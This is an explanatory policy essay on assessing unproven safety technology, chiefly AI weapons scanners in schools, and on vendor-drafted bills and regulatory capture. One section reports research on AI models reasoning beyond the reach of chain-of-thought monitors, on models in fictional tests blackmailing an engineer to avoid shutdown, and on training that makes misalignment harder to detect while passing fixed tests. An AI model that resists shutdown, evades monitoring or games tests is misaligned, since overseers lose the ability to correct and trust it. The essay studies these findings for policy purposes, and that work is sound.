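A licensed verifier and a legislator reading a vendor's bill both have to judge whether a safety method works. A method is *unproven* if nobody has shown that it reduces the harm it targets. This includes both software that only its maker has tried and machines that thousands of schools have used for years, so it helps to distinguish four levels of evidence.

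| Step | What someone has done | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | The company has shown the method working on examples it chose | How often it fails |
| Independent test | Outsiders have tried it on cases they chose | How it performs in daily use |
| Field trial with error rates | People have used it in ordinary conditions and counted its mistakes | Whether anyone is safer |
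| Evidence of less harm | Researchers have compared places with and without it | Whether the benefit will last |

### Demonstrations and success stories

Pluribus News' *AI is a new wedge in gun rights debate* describes a short demonstration by Sam Alaimo of ZeroEyes. In a video scenario, the software spots a man with a rifle and the company alerts the authorities. Alaimo also described two real detections, one of a man napping in a subway station with a pistol on his chest. In January 2026 the company announced that it had passed 1,000 confirmed gun detections, in a press release that Police Magazine published as *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth* (2026).

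The software evidently can find guns, but a total of 1,000 could mean it found 95% of about 1,050 visible guns or 10% of 10,000. A legislator would need to know how many it missed, which a demonstration can't show.

### An independent test that the vendor edited

More is publicly known about Evolv, a Massachusetts company whose walk-through scanners use sensors and AI to look for weapons under clothing and in bags. ZeroEyes and Omnilert look for visible guns in camera footage. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanners and published a score of 2.84 out of 3. In the tests, the scanners detected many types of gun every time.

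NCS4 also wrote a private report, which the surveillance research firm IPVM obtained and BBC News described in *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanners scored only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. WCNC Charlotte reported that the scanners also missed one kind of gun on two walk-throughs. The Intercept (2023) reported that the public version left out the failures.

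Evolv called the test "fully independent". According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, the company paid for it, devised the criteria and edited the report through at least 14 drafts. NCS4 told the BBC that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes only to collect feedback. But those changes deleted the conclusion that the scanners did not detect knives consistently, so a school that read the public report would not have known about the problem. A vendor may have to pay for a test if nobody else will, but it shouldn't choose what the testers measure or which results people see.

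### Errors in ordinary use

New York's police tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. They scanned passengers 2,749 times and got 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners also found 12 knives, so about nine in ten alerts were false. The police did not say whether any of the knives were illegal. The trial couldn't measure how many weapons got through, because the police didn't search everyone the scanners had cleared.

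A 4.29% rate sounds low, but guns are rare enough to make it a serious problem. If *g* is the share of people carrying a gun, *d* the share of guns the scanner catches, and *f* the share of unarmed people who set it off, then:

share of gun alerts that are real = gd ÷ (gd + f(1 − g))

Suppose one passenger in 10,000 carries a gun and the scanner catches 95% of guns. At New York's false alarm rate, about one alert in 450 would be for a gun. A school with 1,000 pupils would wrongly stop about 43 of them every morning, and staff who have searched hundreds of harmless bags may not search the next one carefully. A limit of 5% false positives, like the one in Kansas's 2025 request for proposals, is strict if it means that 5% of alerts can be false, but very loose if it means that 5% of pupils can be wrongly stopped.

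Schools can lower the scanners' sensitivity to reduce false alarms, but they then risk missing more weapons, the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad. In October 2022, a pupil at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, carried a knife past the school's Evolv scanners and stabbed another pupil. Officials then raised the sensitivity, which resulted in "a 50% false alarm rate", according to the FTC, which doesn't specify whether that means half of alarms or half of scans.

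The FTC used that case in its November 2024 complaint against Evolv. It alleged that the company falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The scanners had missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or test results and required it to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

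By then, Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. Wide sales are poor evidence that a safety product works, since Evolv would have passed a thirty-state test like the one in the Kansas budget while the FTC was accusing it of misleading those schools.

Camera software makes different mistakes. In January 2025 a pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate while Omnilert's software was running, and the software didn't detect the gun. Musa reported for CNN that the district blamed the gunman's distance from the cameras, while the company said the gun wasn't visible to them. Omnilert later pointed out that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. Under either explanation, an attacker can avoid detection by keeping a gun hidden until he reaches a place the cameras don't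 cover. Critics quoted in Undark's *As more schools turn to AI weapons detection, questions persist* (2026) said a metal detector probably would have found the Antioch gun.

In December 2025 a Florida middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes flagged a pupil in camouflage who was holding a clarinet like a rifle, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). ZeroEyes employs people to catch such mistakes. But a reviewer who thinks seconds may be critical will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon", Chad Marlow of the ACLU said in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

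### Whether anyone is safer

Researchers haven't clearly shown that even ordinary metal detectors reduce school violence. The Learning Policy Institute, an education research organisation, describes two studies. One found that pupils reported carrying fewer weapons to school, but neither found fewer threats, fights or victims. *Securing schools, protecting minds* (Stilwell, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2005 to 2025 and called the evidence for metal detectors and police in schools mixed. AI detectors are newer, and *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) says schools often adopt such tools without evidence that they are even reliable.

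School shootings are too rare for a modest trial to show whether detectors reduce them. Suppose one school in 5,000 has a shooting in a given year, and researchers compare 5,000 schools that have detectors with 5,000 that don't. If the detectors did nothing, the researchers would expect one shooting in each group. Finding none in the schools with detectors would be weak evidence, because that would happen by chance more than a third of the time. Legislators who insist on evidence of fewer shootings may wait for decades, so they usually have to base their decisions on tests and error rates.

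The evidence for age checks has a similar gap. The Reason Foundation's *The App Store Accountability Act attempts to regulate unproven technology* argues that nobody has shown that age verification works reliably at the scale of an app store. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, generally opposes such mandates, but its complaint about evidence is fair. Yoti, a vendor, reports 94% accuracy for its face scans. If that means a correct answer for 94 users in 100, a store with ten million customers would misclassify 600,000 of them.

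### Methods for making AI models safe

Guns change little from year to year, but developers replace their AI models every few months, so a safety method that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another AI model can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, and step in if it contains something like a plan to hide a mistake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this monitoring as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to oversee AI. Legislators who read the paper in July 2025 might reasonably have required every developer to monitor its models' written reasoning.

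Seventeen months later, that law would have required a method that was becoming less useful. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Developers report the same trend. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

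Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text in initial training, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

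UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight still matters, and matters more because developers can't yet guarantee how their models will behave. But the institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. A statute that named one of these techniques would fix it in law while its inventors are still learning its limits.

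Another approach is to train the model to behave well in the first place. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

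Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, even though a rate of 3% looks like success. The researchers got equally good test results with about a twenty-eighth as much text by training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This model also did better in a broader assessment. The researchers think teaching the principles behind good behaviour works better than showing examples alone.

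This problem affects performance standards as well as mandates. If a law published a fixed set of dilemmas for every model to pass, a developer could train on similar ones, pass, and sell a model that still misbehaved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Requiring a particular kind of training would not be safe either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

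Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, so they are not an independent test, though the company is more believable for having published its failures. Better methods may also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, which improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. Some of these fixes may help only on the benchmarks, but a legislature has little reason to assume that this year's method will still be the best one in five years.

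### How an old method stays in use

*Lock-in* occurs when the law or the cost of switching keeps an older method in use even though a better one exists. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how it can happen without any law. Some technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning they become more useful as more people adopt them. Users learn how to work with them, and manufacturers gain money and experience to improve them.

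Suppose schools choose between two gun detectors, one after another. After *n* schools have adopted a detector, its value to the next school is:

detector A: 10 + 0.1n

detector B: 4 + 0.3n

The first school picks A, because A is worth 10 to it and B is worth 4. A is then worth 10.1 to the second school and B is still worth 4, so that school and every later one also pick A. If 100 schools had all chosen B, it would be worth 34 to the next one, compared with 20 for A after 100 adoptions, but no school gains by choosing B first. Arthur also showed that when buyers have different preferences, a chance run of early sales can put one technology so far ahead that even people who would have preferred the other choose it.

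Economists disagree about how often this happens. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. They found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better, and noted that August Dvorak seemed to have been involved in the main study favouring it. In a market, a buyer convinced that B is better can buy it and show others that it is. A mandate for A removes that option and gives A all the early customers at once.

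Amending a statute takes time even when nobody objects. The Texas legislature, for example, holds regular sessions only every other year, so a researcher who publishes a better method in June of an odd-numbered year may have to wait a year and a half for legislators to return.

People also spend money to comply. Utica's school district paid $3.7 million to put Evolv's scanners in 13 schools. After the stabbing, it replaced the scanners at Proctor High with metal detectors but kept them in the other 12 schools because it couldn't afford replacements, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. Staff later found three more knives in those 12 schools, each time because someone had reported the pupil. A district that has spent its equipment budget may be unable to buy new detectors, even though economists would say that only the price of the new detectors,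 not the $3.7 million already spent, should affect its decision.

After the FTC settlement, Evolv offered 65 districts the chance to end their contracts early, and only five asked to, Blad reported. Some of the rest were probably satisfied, and others may have had no replacement for the scanners.

Finally, the supplier has money to defend the rule. Suppose a mandate makes 1,000 schools each pay $20,000 a year more than they would for a better product. The supplier gains $20 million a year, easily enough to hire lobbyists in the state capital, but no single school would hire one to save $20,000.

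### A six-year example

The choice between mandating one method and setting a performance standard open to any method that meets it depends partly on how likely a better method is to emerge. In a hypothetical case, a harm causes 100 incidents a year. The legislature can immediately require Method A, which prevents 60 of them, or it can pass a performance standard, which starts slowly because regulators have to set up a test and companies have to work out how to pass it. By the third year, a better method that prevents 80 incidents a year might be available.

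| Incidents prevented | Mandate for A | Performance standard, better method arrives | Performance standard, no better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Each of years 3 to 6 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 360 | 410 | 330 |

If *p* is the chance that the better method arrives, the performance standard prevents more incidents on average when:

410p + 330(1 − p) > 360

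This simplifies to 80p > 30, so the open rule is better if the chance exceeds 37.5%.

The answer depends on the length of the period. The slow start allows 30 extra incidents once, while the better method prevents 20 more in every year it is available. Over four years, the chance of a better method would have to exceed 75%, but over ten years only about 19%. The example also assumes that the legislature never updates the mandate. If it replaced A with the better method at the start of year five, the mandate would prevent 400 incidents in that case, and the threshold over six years would rise to 75%. A legislature that amends its laws quickly therefore loses much less by naming a method.

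The example's most generous assumption is that A prevents 60 incidents a year, since nobody knows how many incidents an unproven method prevents. If the true figure were 10, the mandate would prevent only 60 incidents in six years, and everyone would still have to use A. A good performance test would expose the failure, but Kutasov and colleagues' results show how a product can pass a bad test. The example also counts only incidents prevented, so it leaves out the price of each method, the harm from false alarms, and the possibility that mandating A discourages people from inventing something better.

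### The case for acting before the proof is in

The strongest reply is that people also die while lawmakers wait for a better method, which may never arrive. The 30 incidents that the open rule fails to prevent in its first year have victims. Chuck Efstration sponsored Georgia's detector bill and represents the district where a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School in 2024. He told legislators that courts screen visitors even though screening can't stop every attack, and he thinks schools deserve the same protection.

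In February 2026 a Maryland district told families at three high schools about a short trial of AI weapons detection. The next day a 16-year-old shot a classmate at a school outside the trial, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*. Nobody can know whether the system would have found his gun. But a month later an AI detector in Nashville found a loaded handgun in a 17-year-old's backpack, Blad reported. Parents at the Maryland school could reasonably ask why their children had to wait for such a system.

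A mandate can also create the missing evidence. If shootings are too rare to study in 5,000 schools, a law that puts detectors in every school in several states may be the only way to get enough data. That is a good argument for some mandates, but schools would have to report missed weapons and false alarms, and some would have to start later than others. If every school started using its detectors on the same day, researchers couldn't tell whether a later fall in violence came from the detectors or from something else. The Kansas conditions of 2024 did not require schools to report missed weapons or false alarms.

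The case for acting early is strongest when the harm is frequent, an honest test shows the method works at least partly, and the requirement is easy to end, for example through a pilot or an expiry date. The case is much weaker for a method like reading a model's written reasoning, which could lose much of its value before a legislature met again to change the law.

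## Expertise or capture: the arguments over company drafting

A legislator who wants to act before the evidence is complete may find that the people who know most about a technology are the ones selling it. Critics of company drafting think this is when the public is most likely to lose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The company knows more about the technology than the legislature does.
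2. The company gains from particular wording.
3. The legislature can't check the wording.
4. Therefore the law will serve the company at the public's cost.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because wording that helps a company may also help the public, and someone outside the legislature, such as a competitor or a governor, may check it. The argument works better as a claim about what usually happens, which evidence can support or weaken.

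### Three theories of influence

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of that claim in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry might want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitutes or help in fixing prices. ProMarket (2021) explains that it tends to win because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise, while consumers remain uninformed and unorganised. This became known as capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese say in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

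Stigler's theory predicts that a vendor will draft a bill that keeps competitors out, and that the bill will pass if its cost is spread across many buyers who each lose a little. The Kansas conditions of 2024 did keep competitors out. But Stigler was mainly describing what whole industries want, and a criterion that only one supplier meets divides an industry. The excluded firms may be as well informed and as easy to organise as the favoured one, so his theory also predicts that they will fight the bill.

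Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of the article's claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that rules can favour large firms even when they improve health or safety. Requiring companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective protects patients, but a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. A vendor's gain from a bill therefore does not prove that the public loses.

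In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), political scientist Richard Hall and economist Alan Deardorff asked why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds. They suggested that lobbyists are instead giving these allies free information and labour.

Suppose a legislator and her aide have 100 hours for new bills. She wants to make schools safer, which would take 80 hours of research and drafting, and to repair rural roads, which would take 50, so she has time for only one. If a vendor gives her a finished school safety bill that she can review in 20 hours, she has time for both, though the vendor hasn't changed her mind about either goal.

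This theory predicts that vendors will take their bills to sympathetic legislators who are short of time, which fits what Hertel-Fernandez found about ALEC. It seems more favorable to companies than Stigler's theory, but a legislator who accepts a vendor's help can overlook parts of the bill. The legislator agreed with the vendor that schools should be safer, yet she may never have considered whether a seller should need customers in thirty states. She might have considered it if she had spent the 60 hours that the vendor's help saved her.

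In a 2010 article on federal agencies, the law professor Wendy Wagner described a third route, *information capture*, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. Agencies have to consider the public comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company can send more technical material than officials or opponents have time to study.

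Wagner's theory predicts that a vendor's bill will be long and technical, with thick supporting files. The Kansas case fits this poorly, since the conditions took up one paragraph and legislators don't have to read everything a lobbyist sends them. Overload seems more likely after a bill passes, if an agency has to write detailed rules and ask for comments on them.

### What companies know and what they show

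Companies know things that legislators need. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues spoke to a former congressional staff member, who described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime. The officials offered real expertise, the staff member said, "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals". Wei, Ezell and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable.

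Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, research and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
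| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers reflect what these experts had noticed, not how often each channel worked, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. But some experts worried that companies' voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation, and within two years California had built a law around such policies.

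If companies mostly influenced officials by supplying evidence, their public comments should cite plenty of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

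Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Roughly half of business comments cited the company's own work, but the difference from other groups was not statistically reliable. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55% of all self-citations.

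Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, but they could not tell whether any comment changed a rule. Counting citations also misses what a company may know best, such as its own unpublished test results, and lobbyists don't have to cite anything when they email a draft bill to a friendly legislator.

A company knows its own product best, but it may know little about a competitor's product or about what else a school could buy with the money. It can also withhold the most useful facts, as ZeroEyes did with its rate of false alerts. A company's expertise is therefore a better reason to question it closely than to let it write the bill.

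### What companies want the wording to do

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would get weak rules or none. People who warn of capture often have the opposite fear, that large companies will demand strict rules that small ones can't afford. Only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

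*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. A regulatory moat is a rule that protects a company from competition. But this evidence mainly concerns large technology companies, which have many ways to make money. A small firm with one safety product has more to gain from a law that makes people buy it.

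The former congressional staff member described something between a weak rule and a barrier to competitors: a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. The frontier laws partly match this description, because they require safety frameworks, which large developers were already writing. But they exempt smaller developers from that duty, so they do little to hold back small competitors.

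*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) explains that a company can also use a safety or privacy technique to argue that a law shouldn't apply to it. The paper adapts legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. For example, a company might train its AI on *synthetic data*, artificial records that resemble real ones. If a privacy law covers only information about identifiable people, the company can argue that the law doesn't cover records of invented patients, even if it used real patients' records to create them.

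A company can ask for an exemption from a future law. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, calling such software "critically important to AI innovation". The final act exempts some open-source AI systems, but not high-risk ones. The value of such an exemption depends on what counts as open source. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but critics dispute this.

Yew and Judge also criticise developers for presenting safety tests as rigorous enough to support their own frameworks while describing the science behind the tests as too young for binding rules. When California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

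Both claims can be true, because a company may reasonably rely on a test for a decision it can reverse next month, even if the test is too uncertain to put in a statute that could last ten years. A warning against early rules can also be sound even when it suits the company that gives it, as the declining value of monitoring a model's written reasoning shows. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people. Their paper is a conceptual argument supported by examples and doesn't measure how often companies use safety techniques in this way.

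### What a legislature can check

Some clauses of a bill are harder to check than others. A legislature needs a test with cameras, actors and replica guns to find out whether a gun detector catches 90% of visible guns, but a member of staff can find out how many companies have customers in thirty states by telephoning the main sellers. The Kansas legislature did not check the thirty-state condition, although it could have done so in an afternoon.

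Companies can make checking harder by moving the debate to technical details. The former congressional staff member compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Opponents who argue over the numbers will probably lose, because the military knows them better and can always produce more. A legislator may do better to ask why the bill needs a particular condition at all, since asking that requires no engineering knowledge.

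More technical staff would help, but Wei and colleagues found that companies have sometimes funded government positions for people with technical backgrounds. Someone in such a position could spot a badly written clause that everyone else missed. The legislature would still rely on the industry for its knowledge, though less directly than if it used the industry's bill.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) thinks more staff would not solve the problem. He argues that legislatures can't gather enough detailed, fast-changing information to write good rules for particular technologies, and that the largest companies will shape any rules legislatures do write. He would rely mostly on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, which apply whatever the technology.

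The Evolv case partly supports him. The FTC accused the company of false advertising without needing a special law on AI weapons scanners, but it filed its complaint two years after the stabbing in Utica. General law often takes effect after the damage is done, and many safety rules exist to prevent it. General law also doesn't specify which detector a school should buy, so a state that funds detectors still has to write some conditions.

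### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so a company that persuades legislators to pass a good law hasn't captured them. Most of their experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024. The experts suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation and preventing harm, so people can agree about how much influence a company had and still disagree about whether that influence harmed the public interest.

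Warnings about capture are easier to find than measurements of it. Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of how often capture happens.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include lobbying, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, so an instance does not necessarily mean that a company captured a law. The counts also depended on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search.

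Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. This disagreement suggests that even specialists find capture hard to recognise in a news report. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Company-written bills are easier to study in one respect, because matching text can be good evidence of influence. The cost to the public is harder to establish, since it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a detection programme prevents $10 million of harm a year. The vendor charges $8 million if it is the only one that qualifies, but would charge $6 million if it had to compete.

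The vendor's bill leaves the public $2 million better off than no programme would, but $2 million worse off than an open bill would. A sponsor will naturally compare it with no programme, and a critic with the open bill. The critic's comparison is fairer if the legislature could realistically have passed the open bill. If the programme prevents only $5 million of harm, the public loses under either bill, and the argument about competition has drawn attention away from whether the product works.

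### Shared text, rivals and advocates

Defenders of company drafting can also argue that many states benefit from using the same text. If four states define a hiring tool in four ways, an employer that operates in all of them may need four sets of tests and notices. A shared definition saves that work. But the states don't need a company to write one. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has written model laws for them since the 1890s. Shared text also spreads mistakes, as when Kansas copied Utah's patent requirement.

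Competitors provide a second safeguard. They understand the product, have a reason to read the bill closely, and can tell legislators which of its conditions they don't meet. This works only if they hear about the bill in time, and companies founded after it passes have no chance to object.

Defenders can fairly add that advocacy groups write bills too, and that confidence in a cause can produce bad wording as easily as a profit motive can. Companies and advocacy groups may also support the same rules. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists.

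The comparison is a useful warning that a bill with sincere supporters can still have a hidden beneficiary. Parents who want safer schools may support a gun detection bill without knowing that only one company qualifies for the money. But the comparison doesn't show that the supporters are wrong. The Baptists could have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers made money from the ban, and the parents may be right that schools need protection.

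### A lighter rule and a required product

Companies face different opponents depending on what they ask for. Suppose five companies sell hiring software, and a lighter rule would save each $2 million a year in testing. The rule would also cost 500,000 job applicants an average of $20 each in lost job opportunities. The companies' total gain equals the applicants' total loss, at $10 million. All five companies have reason to support the bill, but hardly any applicant will travel to the state capital over $20, and most will never know they lost it.

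Suppose five companies each earn $2 million a year from selling gun detectors to schools, and a bill would give the whole $10 million to one of them. The other four would each lose $2 million a year, and could tell a reporter or a governor which condition in the bill shut them out. Companies are therefore much more likely to object when a bill requires one competitor's product than when it relaxes a rule for the whole industry.

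The cases mostly fit this pattern. Omnilert publicly opposed the Kansas conditions that favoured ZeroEyes, and Google opposed app store laws that Meta supported. Civil liberties, consumer and youth groups, which had no competing products, were the main critics of Workday's definitions and of the chatbot exemptions Google was said to favour.

Competitors may even support a bill that lets them compete, as GeoComm did in Wisconsin. Schools and taxpayers then have to object without their help, and even strong objections may come too late. In Kansas, only the governor's veto removed the conditions.

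These cases probably also exaggerate how reliably competitors speak up, because reporters often learn about a bill from a competitor's complaint. If a bill fits one supplier and no rival notices, it may become law without any news coverage, so a lack of complaints is reassuring only if competitors exist and have seen the text.

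## How to recognise a bill built around one supplier

A legislative aide doesn't have to wait for an excluded competitor to complain. With a telephone and a search engine, the aide can check a bill in about a day:

1. Count the suppliers. List every product sold for the same purpose and mark which of the bill's conditions each one meets today.
2. Send the text to those companies and to at least one independent tester, and ask what they would change. Do this before lunch, because replies take time.
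3. Ask what harm each condition prevents.
4. Search for the bill's most unusual phrases in other states' bills, patents, trademarks and sales material.
5. Look up the bill and the likely vendor in lobbying registers.
6. Ask the sponsor and the vendor who wrote the text.

A day is usually enough time to find out whether anyone independent has tested a product, though not whether it works.

### A clause about companion chatbots

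Suppose a bill to protect teenagers requires every companion chatbot to pass its output through a patented rule engine already used in ten states. A rule engine checks each reply against a list of written rules before the user sees it, and blocks any reply that breaks one. One rule might block the word "kiss" in conversations with children. The clause and the five products an aide finds in this example are invented.

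| Product | Rule engine? | Patented? | States where its business customers are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| B | Yes | No | 22 |
| C | Yes | Application pending | 3 |
| D | No, an AI model judges each reply | Yes | 31 |
| E | No, an AI model judges each reply | No | 40 |

Only A meets all three conditions. The aide can cross out one condition at a time to see which of them keep competitors out. B would also qualify without the patent condition, and D would without the rule engine condition. Crossing out the ten-state condition lets nobody in yet, because C has no patent, but once C gets its patent, only that condition will keep it out.

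Requiring a patent doesn't make the engine any better at protecting a child. Use in ten states shows that the engine sells, which is poor evidence that it is reliable, though the sponsor might argue otherwise. The clause also doesn't define "use". If a chatbot company in California has users all over the country, its filter could count as in use in one state or in fifty. On the broader reading, C might already meet the condition.

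Requiring a rule engine has some bearing on safety, because inspectors can read the rules and the engine applies them the same way every time. But the rule about kissing would also block *Sleeping Beauty* and let through a flirtatious message that avoided the listed words. An AI model like D's might catch that message, though it would make other mistakes. The aide should therefore ask A for results from an independent test rather than another demonstration.

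The aide needs to search for a phrase that two people are unlikely to have chosen independently. "Companion chatbot" is too common. But suppose the bill's definitions call the rule engine a "deterministic dialogue safeguard", and the aide finds that phrase in bills in two other states and in a brochure that A published a year before the earliest of those bills. The dates matter because a company might also copy a phrase from a bill to advertise that its product complies. An ordinary search is enough for one phrase, though text-matching software can compare whole bills. The Open States project, where Pham and colleagues got their bills, gives free access to bills from Congress and the states.

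Exact-phrase searches miss small changes in wording. Wisconsin's law defines "critical mapping data", according to Moore's *2023 Wisconsin Act 199* (2024), so a search for "critical incident mapping data", the phrase Critical Response Group tried to trademark, would miss it. Repeating the search with a word left out can catch such changes.

The lobbying registers show that A has hired lobbyists in all three states. Together with the brochure, this is good evidence that A supplied the phrase, though someone else may have written the rest of the clause.

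The aide asks the sponsor who sent the first draft and to see the email it came with. The aide also asks A whether it has given similar text to other legislators, whether it owns or has applied for patents on the method, and which competitors it thinks could comply. A lobbyist who brings a bill should say who the client is. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Rule 5.27. Lobbying Activity Disclosure Requirements* (2014) requires lobbyists to do this and allows any state official they lobby to ask who the client is. In the invented case, the sponsor got the text from a children's charity, and the charity says A's lawyer drafted the definitions.

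By late afternoon, B has replied that it never applied for a patent because it publishes its rules for anyone to use. A university researcher has offered to test all five products on the same 2,000 chatbot replies. The aide can now tell the committee that only one product qualifies, that the patent condition excludes its closest competitor without protecting anyone, and that an independent comparison would take three weeks.

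If competitors don't reply, a hearing record may show whether they had a chance to object. A Wisconsin Senate committee heard the school mapping bill in September 2023. The only speakers were the bill's sponsor and a representative of GeoComm, a competitor of Critical Response Group, and nobody registered against the bill, according to the Wisconsin Senate's *Record of Committee Proceedings* (2023). Because a competitor spoke at the hearing and nobody registered against the bill, the record is better evidence that the bill was open to other suppliers than silence from competitors would be.

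### Hard cases

Sometimes a single firm qualifies because only its product works. Suppose the chatbot bill instead required a filter to catch 95% of harmful replies in a public laboratory's test, and only A passed. A would again be the only firm to qualify, but the bill's only condition would concern the harm itself, and B could qualify by improving its product.

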